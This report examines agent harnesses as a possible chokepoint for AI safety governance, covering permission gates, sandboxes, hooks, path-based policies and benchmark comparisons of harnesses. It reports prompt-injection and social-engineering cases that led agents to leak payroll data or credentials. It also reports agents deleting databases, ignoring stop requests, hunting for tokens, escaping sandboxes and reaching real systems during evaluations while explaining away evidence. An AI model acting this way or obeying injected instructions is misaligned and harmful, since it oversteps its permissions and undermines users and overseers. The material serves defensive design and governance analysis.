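# Agent harnesses as a chokepoint for AI safety governance

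## What is an agent harness, and what would make it a chokepoint?

An agent harness is the software between an AI model and the outside world. A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. It can write a command that deletes a folder, but the harness has to run it. The harness also puts together the text the model receives, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and applies any rules about which actions are allowed. An AI agent is a model running inside a harness that lets it take actions over many steps.

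Agents now send email, change code and spend money on people's behalf, so it matters who can stop them from doing harm. Whoever controls the harness may be able to. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, makes one of the strongest cases for this view. It argues that everything reaching the model passes through the harness, and that nothing the agent tries to do takes effect until the harness has handled it. If that's right, the harness might be a chokepoint, meaning a place in a supply chain that few parties control and that is hard to bypass. Credo AI has a commercial interest in this claim, which is somewhat oversimplified but worth testing.

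### Model, harness, environment, platform

The word "harness" is recent and people use it loosely. Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a July 2026 report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, defines it as the runtime infrastructure around one or more language models that does four jobs. It mediates between the model's output and any action outside. It maintains state from one model call to the next. It constrains which actions the model can select, and it keeps memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. ("Runtime" means that all this happens while the agent is working, as opposed to during training.)

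Liu separates the harness from the environment and from the platform. The environment is where the agent does its task, including files, browsers, databases and a bank's payment system. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent, such as a supplier's paid model access or an app marketplace. Some things fit more than one category. WhatsApp is a way to reach the agent when a user texts it, and part of the environment when the agent texts somebody else.

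Many agent systems from 2023 and 2024 were what Liu calls agentic workflows, in which a developer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model fills in some of them. In a harness, the model picks its own steps, and the developer only sets the conditions under which it may do so. Someone can find out what a workflow will do by reading its pipeline, but a harness has no pipeline, so they have to inspect the conditions instead.

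Definitions of a harness differ. *AI Harness Engineering* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the model, the harness and the environment. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) treats tools as a fourth component. It limits the harness to instructions and guardrails, and its environment includes the product in which the agent runs, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Liu classifies Claude Code as a harness. A law requiring "the harness" to keep logs would therefore cover different software depending on which definition its drafter used. Liu's wider definition seems better for questions of control, because a single program often does both the checking and the running.

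The choice of harness also changes what a model can do. Liu reports that on WildClawBench, a set of long tasks with real tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% inside Claude Code and 56.8% inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Liu warns that such figures are not clean estimates of the harness's own effect.

Within the running agent Liu distinguishes eight layers, as an aid to analysis and not as a formal standard.

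| Layer | What it settles | What someone can set there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Which model writes text and proposes actions | Choice of model, tests of the model |
| 2. Provider access | Where model calls go | Supplier, fallback, local or hosted model |
| 3. Context | What information the model gets at each call | Standing instructions, skill files, summaries |
| 4. Tools | Which outside capabilities the agent has | Tool list, credentials, read or write access |
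| 5. Governance | When a proposed action may become a real one | Permission rules, human approval, isolation |
| 6. Orchestration | How the loop runs, delegates and stops | Step limits, scope of sub-agents |
| 7. Session | What persists between steps and after interruptions | History, checkpoints, logs |
| 8. Entry point | How people start, watch and interrupt the agent | Chat app, dashboard, override |

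The table maps the whole running agent. Layer 1 is the model, and layers 2 to 8 are the harness. Layer 5 holds the permission gate, which allows a proposed action, blocks it or sends it to a human. A weakness at one layer isn't visible at the others. An agent with a strict permission gate but no step limit can still loop forever, and if an agent has good permission rules but no log, nobody can reconstruct what it did.

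### One invoice, from text message to log entry

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, using whichever model they like. An independent non-profit foundation develops it, and OpenAI has hired its creator, as All Things Open reported in *OpenClaw*.

Suppose a small business owner runs OpenClaw on an office computer. She has installed a skill, which is a package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a task. Hers teaches the agent to pay bills by running a small payment program from the command line. She sends it a bill over WhatsApp with the words "pay this invoice". She is the deployer, the person who puts the agent to work and grants it access to accounts and data.

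WhatsApp carries the message to the harness and could block it by refusing to let an automated agent use the account. The deployer can also block messages, using an OpenClaw setting that restricts which WhatsApp senders the agent will deal with. This can stop a stranger's "pay this invoice" before it reaches the model.

Next the harness assembles the model's input. OpenClaw's own description of the sequence, *Agent loop*, lists a base prompt, the skills, context files and any overrides for that run. The conversation and the new message also go in. The skill author has influence at this step, since a line such as "confirm the amount before paying" may prevent a wrong payment, and a line telling the model to skip confirmation may cause one. Liu regards a skill file as executable in effect, because the model reads it and the harness lets the model act on what it has read. Still, the model may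 not follow an instruction in its prompt. The deployer has firmer control, because OpenClaw lets a plug-in narrow the list of tools offered for a given turn, on setups that support this. If the command-line tool is missing from the list, the model cannot propose the payment.

The harness now sends the text to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this exchange in OpenAI's harness, and OpenClaw's follows the same pattern. The model either gives a final answer or makes a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. For a payment, the model writes a few lines of text naming the payment program, the payee and the amount, but doesn't send the money itself.

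If the owner uses a hosted model, the model supplier (the company that runs the model and sells access to it) receives the invoice and generates the tool call on its own servers, so it can catch the proposed payment before the harness can. It could train the model to decline such requests, filter them, or close the account. But the supplier may not be able to tell from the text whether the business really owes the money. A deployer whom one supplier turns away can also go elsewhere, because OpenClaw works with several suppliers and with models that run on the user's own hardware, where no supplier is involved at this step.

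The returned tool call then goes to the permission gate. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs on the host machine only if the general policy, a list of allowed commands and, where the settings require it, a human all permit it. If OpenClaw's general settings conflict with the machine's own approvals file, the stricter one applies. If human approval is required but OpenClaw cannot reach an approval screen, it denies the command by default. OpenClaw can also send the approval prompt through a chat app, which incidentally gives the messaging service a second chance to hold up the payment.

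The deployer has most of the power over this gate. The rules sit in a file on her machine, and she can set them to block everything, ask every time or allow everything. The harness maker wrote the gate and chose its default setting, which presumably decides the matter for anyone who never opens the settings. According to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, host commands ran without a prompt by default unless the user tightened the rules, so the invoice would go through unchecked on a machine with those settings. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, a blog post from about the same time, introduced an optional mode in which a second model reviews commands that aren't on the allowed list, approves single low-risk ones and refers the rest to a human. The project kept the default, citing operator choice, though the July version of the documentation no longer describes prompt-free running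 as the default.

The skill author can also influence which commands the gate allows. OpenClaw has a convenience setting that allows programs named in known skills to run on machines paired with the main one. With that setting on, installing the bill-paying skill also allows its payment program on those machines.

Then the payment program runs and contacts the bank. The harness can cut off a program that hangs, but it can do little about a transfer already under way. The bank, which belongs to the environment, could still refuse, and it may know more about the payee than anyone earlier in the chain. If the connection drops and the agent tries again, the business may pay twice, so Liu wants tools that can repeat a step without repeating its effect.

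Codex's design also weakens Credo AI's claim. Codex has a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach, but Bolin explains that it covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for plugging outside services into agents, have to enforce their own guardrails. Requests to these tools pass through the harness, but the tools may then act outside it. OpenAI's servers provide Codex's web search, so a search can take place without the harness running anything.

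When the program reports success, the harness adds the result to the conversation and sends it to the model, which produces another tool call or a reply. If the model is hosted, its supplier learns only at this point that the payment went through. The supplier could refuse to continue, a rule set by the deployer could cancel the reply, or WhatsApp could decline to deliver it, but the money has already left the account.

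Finally, OpenClaw saves a transcript of the session and keeps a separate audit ledger, which notes what ran and how it ended without copying the messages, the commands or their results. A log can't stop a payment, but a deployer who reads it may stop the next one. The foundation behind OpenClaw collects no usage data by default beyond a version check, so it never learns about the invoice, even though its code handled every step. A company that hosts its harness as a service would be much better placed to notice a problem and intervene. Liu's examples include Manus, a closed agent product of that kind, whose maker could presumably add a new check for every user at once.

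### Five tests of a chokepoint

Earlier AI policy paid little attention to the harness and focused on computing hardware and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that hardware is much easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily share while keeping their own copies. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large, power-hungry data centre, which is hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips, officials can measure and verify computing power, and a few firms dominate several key steps in making the chips. Weights became a worry in their own right because they are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, so a developer's best chance to hold back a dangerous model comes before the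 weights get out. There was also less to govern outside the model when the typical product was a chatbot. Anthropic observes that most policy discussion still centres on the model, which it calls understandable because core capabilities come from there. Liu finds that most international and national instruments that bear on agents do not explicitly name the harness.

The case for chips is an instance of an older legal problem. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. Together, the work on hardware and gatekeepers suggests five tests for any layer proposed as a chokepoint.

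1. Few controllers. This is a count of how many parties a government would have to persuade or compel. A layer with ten thousand independent owners fails, however responsible each of them may be.

2. High cost of going around. What matters is how much a determined person loses by avoiding the layer, whether in money, time or the quality of what they end up with. If the detour is a free download, the layer mostly restrains people who would have behaved anyway.

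3. Sight of the harmful act. The controller has to be able to tell the harmful act from the harmless ones around it, and that usually takes context as well as access. A forged invoice and an honest one look the same to a party that sees only the amount.

4. Power to stop it in time. There must be a moment before the harm when a person or a program can refuse, and the refusal has to hold. An audit log gives sight without this power. A party that can cut off an account but learns of the harm a week later has power without the timing.

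5. Low cost to harmless use. A controller could do very well on stopping harm by blocking everything. CDT's *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), a paper on internet intermediaries such as access providers and websites, warned that gatekeeping duties force them to monitor or limit how people use their services. Lost privacy belongs in this test, and so do delay and the useful tasks that a nervous gatekeeper turns away.

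The tests conflict with each other. Better visibility tends to mean more surveillance of ordinary users. Having few controllers makes a rule easier to enforce, but it also gives those few a lot of power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy and the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through hardware.

All five concern what a controller can do, and whether it is willing to do it is a separate problem. Spier and Van Loo (2025), writing about the legal immunity of online platforms, argue that platforms can feasibly use automated monitoring to prevent harm but also have financial incentives to allow bad actors. A company that can see a harm and stop it may still earn more by letting it continue.

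## Which safety controls can a harness enforce, and where do they fail?

The business owner who lets an agent pay her invoices can choose from seven main kinds of control: permission gates, sandboxes, narrowly scoped credentials, hooks, limits on steps and spending, interruption and rollback, and logs. The harness maker builds most of them and sets the defaults, but the owner may have to switch on the strongest ones herself.

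### Seven controls

In its simplest form, a permission gate asks a person to approve each tool call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version that handles most calls without asking a person. It automatically allows harmless tools on a fixed list, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Everything else goes to a second model, which receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. The second model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the call again at more length.

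On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, this gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. The maker writes the basic rules of such a gate, deployers can add their own, and users decide the cases that still need a human.

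A gate evaluates a command using only its text and the conversation, and cannot control what a program does once the command has started it. A sandbox restricts the program as it runs. If the program tries to open a file or network connection outside the sandbox's limits, the operating system refuses, regardless of the model's intent. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, because commands inside the boundary could run without approval.

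A sandbox can restrict less than its name implies. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and, like the one in Codex, covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The agent's file tools and any local tool servers run outside it. By default, a sandboxed command can still read most of the machine, including the files where developers keep their keys. Users can tighten all of this in the settings. Red Hat (2026), which sells infrastructure software, adds in a developer guide that a sandbox confines the code an agent runs, but the agent itself remains one process with one set of permissions.

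Narrowly scoped credentials limit the damage if an action gets past both the gate and the sandbox. A credential is a password or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. The harness can obtain one for a single job and let it expire. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes an arrangement in which temporary cloud machines get credentials that last ten minutes and never hold a standing key to the model, GitHub or a cloud account. The business owner would ideally have a token that can pay only her known suppliers, up to £500 a time, but her bank has to offer one. Even then, the bank can't tell from a valid token whether a particular invoice is genuine.

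A hook is a small program that the deployer attaches at a fixed point in the harness's cycle. Before a tool call, the harness passes the proposed call to the hook, which can block it. A company might use one to reject payments to any supplier missing from its accounts. After the call, a hook can inspect the result before the model receives it. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in check at this point, which scans web pages, files and other results for text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, and attaches a warning if it finds any. A check after the call may protect the next step, but it can't undo a payment the call has already made.

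Hooks also create a risk, because they run outside Claude Code's sandbox with the user's full access. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of a flaw that let a hook in a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now reads a project's settings only after the user agrees.

A harness can limit steps and spending without judging the agent's actions. It counts tool calls or money and stops the run at a number the deployer chose. *Where the check lives* (2026), a blog post on agent security, describes an incident at the research group Epoch AI in which 40 agents were given an impossible task and told never to stop. In three hours they made 36,411 calls to a decoy service, or about 900 each. At an even pace, a cap of 100 calls would have stopped each agent within about twenty minutes. But a cap doesn't prevent a single disastrous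 call. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, repeats a company founder's account of a coding agent that deleted the firm's entire production database and its backups with one request to a cloud provider.

Lambert also cites an AI worker at Meta whose OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. A "stop" typed into the chat is text that the model has to interpret. The harness can stop the agent without the model's cooperation by ending the process or refusing further tool calls. For example, after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode automatically halts the model and calls in the user, or ends the run if no user is there.

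Rollback is harder because some actions are irreversible, such as sending an email that the recipient then reads. Liu recommends making agents' changes reversible, which works well for files if the harness keeps earlier copies. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, also has a folder-sharing mode that lets the agent write files but not delete them.

Logs record what happened. Usually the maker designs their format and the deployer decides how long to keep them. They can miss facts that an investigator needs. Anthropic warns that if a hidden instruction has steered the agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Logs also collect the private material that the other controls are meant to protect. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) suggests splitting them, so that auditors can read a short record of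 decisions while the full contents stay under tighter access controls.

### Rules over a whole path of actions

An allow-list checks each action separately, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. Suppose the business owner's agent may read the files on her computer and email her suppliers. It needs the payroll file to prepare wages, and it writes to suppliers every day. Then an invoice arrives with a hidden instruction to attach the payroll file to the reply. The agent reads the file and emails it to the supplier, revealing everyone's salary, and the allow-list permits both actions. Removing either permission would have prevented the leak, but the agent needs both to do its job.

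Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each action against everything the agent has already done, a sequence they call the path. A policy is then a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A identifies the agent, P is its path so far, s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that carrying out s* would break the policy.

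One of the paper's example policies fits the payroll case. Each source of data carries a sensitivity label, and the system records the highest label among the sources the agent has read during the task. An action that sends something outside the company scores that highest label divided by the top of the scale, and any other action scores 0. If payroll is a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, an email to the supplier scores 0 when the agent has read only public material, and 0.75 once it has opened the payroll file. The organisation decides in advance which scores let the action pass, which pause it for a human, and which end the task. For most policies, the system can keep a short running summary (highest label so far, number of steps, whether a human has approved) instead of rereading the whole path at every step.

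The shared record Σ is for agents that work together. One agent might read the payroll file and hand a summary to another, which then sends the email. The sending agent's path doesn't include reading the payroll file, so a policy applied only to that path would not flag the email.

With several policies in force, the scores combine into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

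v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Three policies that each return 0.2 give a combined risk of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Kaptein and colleagues therefore warn that many mild policies may together block an action that no single policy would block. The formula also assumes that violations are independent, but they often aren't. One bad email can break both a privacy rule and an approval rule, and in such cases the formula overstates the risk. The aim is to get as much useful work as possible out of the agents while keeping expected violations within a budget.

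Ordinary access control is a special case of this function that depends only on the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. An instruction in the prompt isn't a case of this function, because it makes some paths less likely without stopping any of them.

This is a useful way to specify what a harness should check, but so far it's mostly a design, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that makes a policy engine of this kind. The engine's scores are still severity ratings, not measured probabilities, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three in four such emails leak something. The payroll policy doesn't check the email's contents, so a harmless reply to the supplier also scores 0.75.

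An agent that can write code is harder to control because it can put the reading and the sending into one script, which the policy engine may record as a single step. *Tether* (2026) approaches this by running code in a sandbox and tracking its processes, files and network calls. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan paths to stay just under the thresholds, an assumption they call fragile. It does look fragile, given that Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox merely to finish a task.

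Some rules don't belong in a policy engine, however good it is. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, ask whether the system can observe the event in time, whether the rule is clear enough for a program to decide, whether stepping in would still help, and whether evidence survives for a later check. "No payment above £1,000 without approval" does well on all four, but "Pay only for work that was done properly" needs a human to decide, because no program can tell from an invoice whether the work was any good.

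### Hidden instructions, broad access and tired users

Instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, like the line in the supplier's invoice, are called prompt injections. Skills can contain them too. Models have become fairly good at ignoring them. In a test that Anthropic cites, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts, which is feasible for anyone who can email an agent for free.

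An attacker can also get past a harness's controls by tricking the user. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher posing as a collaborator persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Along with routine steps, the prompt included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The filters check for departures from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the leak.

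Those limits also have to be narrow. Cowork's network rules let the agent contact Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work otherwise. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account through that permitted address, even though the sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

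Broad credentials can cause damage even without an attacker. Anthropic designed auto mode drawing on an internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one logged incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other tokens to try. Both were attempts to be helpful. A narrower credential would have limited the damage from the first mistake, and keeping spare tokens out of reach would have prevented the second.

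Approval prompts also depend on the user's attention and judgement. Claude Code users approved about 93% of them. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic believes that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more. Some users turn the prompts off altogether, even though the setting's name warns that this is dangerous. Prompts are also little use to someone who can't understand the commands in them. For that reason Cowork, which Anthropic built for office workers, runs the agent's code inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) instead of relying on the user's judgement.

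### The test agents that reached real systems

An isolation setting can fail without anyone noticing. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* reports that GitHub released a checker for companies' coding-agent settings in September 2026 because malformed files could stop policies from taking effect. By then, several AI companies had learned how much can depend on an isolation setting.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In the tests, a model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. But a configuration mistake in environments built by an outside partner had left internet access open, so the models could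 reach real systems without breaking out of the test environment.

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures. In a fuller assessment that September, it also blamed the models. It found that they had shown biased reasoning, with one explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued a narrow task recklessly. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four cases. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic is assessing its own models here, but it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate as well.

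Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still often enough that the harness's controls are needed. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions in real time, reliably caught this behaviour. Auto mode's gate would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact missed one case because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. That supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, though auto mode would also have missed a case.

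Anthropic had logs of the fourth incident, which happened in January, but didn't find it until August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million.

Configuring a sandbox correctly doesn't prevent every failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites an OpenAI test in which models used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox, and a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude model misused internet access that testers had deliberately given it. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the test environment, and monitor each run live. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because falsely telling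 a model that there is no internet gives it a reason to doubt that what it finds is real.

### Enforcement outside the agent's process

An agent often runs on the same machine, and with the same access, as the software meant to restrain it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write and run code can in principle write code that gets around checks inside its own process. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists a related high-severity flaw in OpenClaw, which concerned the agent's ability to change the harness's own settings. OpenClaw had relied on a list of forbidden changes. Since version 2026.4.23, it has rejected all changes except the few on a list of permitted ones.

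In *Agent harness engineering*, a Red Hat article, Shaket and Mark Vaykhansky (2026) draw the general conclusion that capabilities may move into the model, but infrastructure has to enforce permissions, sandboxing and policy. In practice, this infrastructure is the operating system's kernel, which every program must go through to open a file or a connection, along with network filters and separate services that hold the credentials. Red Hat argues that a model can reason its way around guardrails at the model layer, but not around restrictions the kernel enforces. Its own offering uses OpenShell, an open-source sandbox system that NVIDIA started, to restrict files, system calls and each program's network access.

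Red Hat has a commercial interest here, but others have reached similar designs. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Jaloza (2026) describes Microsoft's choice between human review, which made one of its agents safer but less autonomous, and standing credentials, which kept the agent autonomous but raised the risk. Microsoft moved control into the runtime around the model. OpenAI runs persistent agents with trusted control services, sandboxing, automatic review and an identity for each agent.

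The argument seems right but incomplete, because a check also has to cover every route the agent can take. *The layer the agent cannot reach* (2026), another blog post, describes a filter that the developer Alcides Fonseca built between agents and their outside tool servers. The filter could track private data from one tool to another and stop it from leaving. But harnesses also read files, browse the web and call services directly, and none of that traffic went through the filter. Fonseca concluded that it was useless for everyday security in a harness.

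The kernel can keep the payment program from contacting any address except the bank's, but it has no information about who the payee is or what the owner asked for. The harness has that information, so a deployer who wants firm limits and sensible decisions needs controls in both.

One drawback of these controls is delay. *Where the check lives* reports results for CapScope, a research harness from Peking University. With a conventional list of forbidden actions, 46 of 75 injected attacks succeeded and the average time was 145 seconds. When software outside the model's context issued the permissions, only 3 of 75 succeeded, but the average time rose to 316 seconds. False alarms also take up time. *The layer the agent cannot reach* gives a false-positive rate of 23% for one group of agents whose controls judged commands by their form rather than their effects. That is far higher than auto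 mode's 0.4%, although the two figures come from different work.

Controls also take work to set up, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine. Any failure at start-up made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. If a separate policy engine goes down, the organisation must either halt every agent or let them run unchecked.

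The harness therefore looks less like a single point of control. Oracle, the database company, says the harness holds the rules, while identity systems, tool servers and database permissions enforce them. According to Red Hat, customers who run Claude's code in their own sandboxes are responsible for isolation and credential protection inside them. A regulator who imposed duties only on harness makers would miss much of the enforcement.

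### OpenClaw's account of its own boundary

OpenClaw leaves much of its security to the deployer, and its documentation says so openly. The documentation treats the Gateway, the part of the harness that holds the chat connections, credentials and approval rules, as trusted, and separates it from the places where commands may run. With sandboxing on, the default container has no network access and no administrator rights. If the settings require a sandbox and none is available, the command fails. This setup is stricter than Claude Code's sandbox, which lets commands read most of the machine.

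But OpenClaw's sandbox is also off by default, and according to the September documentation, commands still run on the host without prompts unless the deployer changes the settings. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this intentional, because the product is designed for one trusted operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message the agent shares its powers, so if the business owner lets her assistant text the agent, the assistant can pay bills too.

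The same page describes command approvals as "guardrails for operator intent" and recommends sandboxing and a separate host for strong boundaries. It advises deciding first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and assuming that someone will manipulate the model. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own failures, but Cowork puts the agent's code in a virtual machine by default, so inexperienced users don't have to ask for that protection.

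OpenClaw also closes reports of prompt injection as "no action" unless the attack gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This is defensible, because no harness maker can promise that a model will never be fooled. However, a default installation has no sandbox or approval prompts, so a hidden instruction that made the agent delete the owner's files might not count as a vulnerability. OpenClaw provides two commands that show whether a sandbox is active and whether the settings are risky, but the owner would have to know to run them.

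## Why do companies want to own the harness, and can that advantage last?

OpenClaw's developers give their harness away, but other firms pay a lot to get into the harness business. Investors value Cursor, which makes a coding harness, at $50 billion, according to Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering Real?*, and OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator. The same newsletter points out that people usually credit the harness or the model depending on which one they sell.

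Whether the advantage lasts matters for safety because harness owners set the defaults. If a few firms can keep their customers, a government has to persuade only those firms. But users who dislike a permission gate can find a harness without one if anyone can build an equally good harness in a week.

### Does a company's own harness get better results?

Anthropic and OpenAI know their own models better than outsiders do, so their harnesses may get better results from them. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 80 programming tasks in Anthropic's agent software and the same 80 in deepagents, a third-party harness that works with many suppliers' models. GPT-5.5 did the same in OpenAI's Codex and in deepagents. Each task ran twice in each setup, and hidden tests determined whether the solution worked.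 The tasks came from private company code and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

Arjmandi found no average advantage for the supplier's own harness, but the test was too small to rule out a difference of several points either way. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness solved 48.8% of the tasks and deepagents solved 50.0%, a difference of −1.25 points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +7.5). With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's harness solved 55.6% and deepagents solved 54.4%, a difference of +1.25 points (95% confidence interval −4.4 to +6.9).

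The Opus average also combines opposite results. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 tasks from company code and led by 23.7 points on the 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. The harnesses differed more clearly in speed. With Opus, deepagents hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, while Anthropic's harness hit it in one. In 11 of those 32 runs, however, deepagents had already produced a working solution.

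Arjmandi switched off the suppliers' approval prompts and sandboxes, so the results measure problem-solving, not safety. Arjmandi's company, evolutionID, runs a platform that supports several harnesses, so it may benefit if customers think harnesses are interchangeable.

A larger comparison had a similar result. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in Claude Code, in the open-source OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. (This Liu did not write the United Nations University report.) They also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code,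 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Scores did differ for some pairings of model and harness. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. The Qwen gap seems to come from a simple difference in how the harnesses handled replies that hit the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and all but one failed.

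### Why Endor Labs found bigger differences

Endor Labs, which markets a "security harness" for coding agents, has reported much larger gaps. Plate (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex*, found that GPT-5.5 produced working code on 61.5% of tasks in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* later re-scored the pair at 62.6% and 84.9%, still a gap of 22 points. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 59.8% in Claude Code and 72.6% in Cursor, and Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, attributed the difference to the harness.

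The ranking reversed with Sonnet 5, which scored 83.2% in Claude Code and only 63.1% in Cursor, as Compagna (2026) reported in *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor*. By then Endor Labs had tested five Claude models in both harnesses. Cursor led on the other four by 1.7 to 12.8 points. Its average lead across all five is 0.9 points, which is very close to what Arjmandi and Liu and Han would predict. The GPT-5.5 result in Codex stands out.

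The individual large gaps have several causes. Some of the difference may be chance, because Endor Labs runs each combination only once per task, and Liu and Han cite earlier work in which ten runs of one unchanged setup varied by up to 6 points. Time limits also matter, since Sonnet 5 ran out of time on 65 of 200 tasks in Cursor and on 20 in Claude Code. Endor Labs also disqualifies answers that the model seems to have memorised from the original fix, which removed 38 of Fable 5's answers in Claude Code and 29 in Cursor. The model itself may also have differed slightly, because Cursor was serving a mix of Fable 5 variants with and without extended reasoning during the test.

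In *Sonnet 5 vs Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) removed the timed-out tasks and the memorised answers. Sonnet 5's 20-point gap between harnesses nearly disappeared, with scores of 93.0% in Cursor and 91.3% in Claude Code. Fable 5 still had a large gap, scoring 93.7% in Cursor and 80.8% in Claude Code. But the harnesses were no longer compared on the same tasks, because more tasks had timed out in Cursor, and the slow tasks were probably harder.

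How much text a model can take in at once may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares a harness with and without a feature that shortens old tool results as the conversation fills the available space. According to Arjmandi's summary, the feature roughly doubled success when space was tight and made almost no difference when there was plenty.

A harness can matter a great deal when paired with a particular model, usually because something specific goes wrong. This makes a harness worth testing before relying on it, but it is weak evidence that its owner has a lasting lead, because a company can fix a time-out or a cut-off reply in its next release. In April, Plate suspected a systematic limitation in Codex. By September, Codex with a newer model was second on Endor Labs' leaderboard at 82.1%, behind Claude Code at 87.2% (Haynes, 2026, *Better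 models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*).

### How a harness changes the bill

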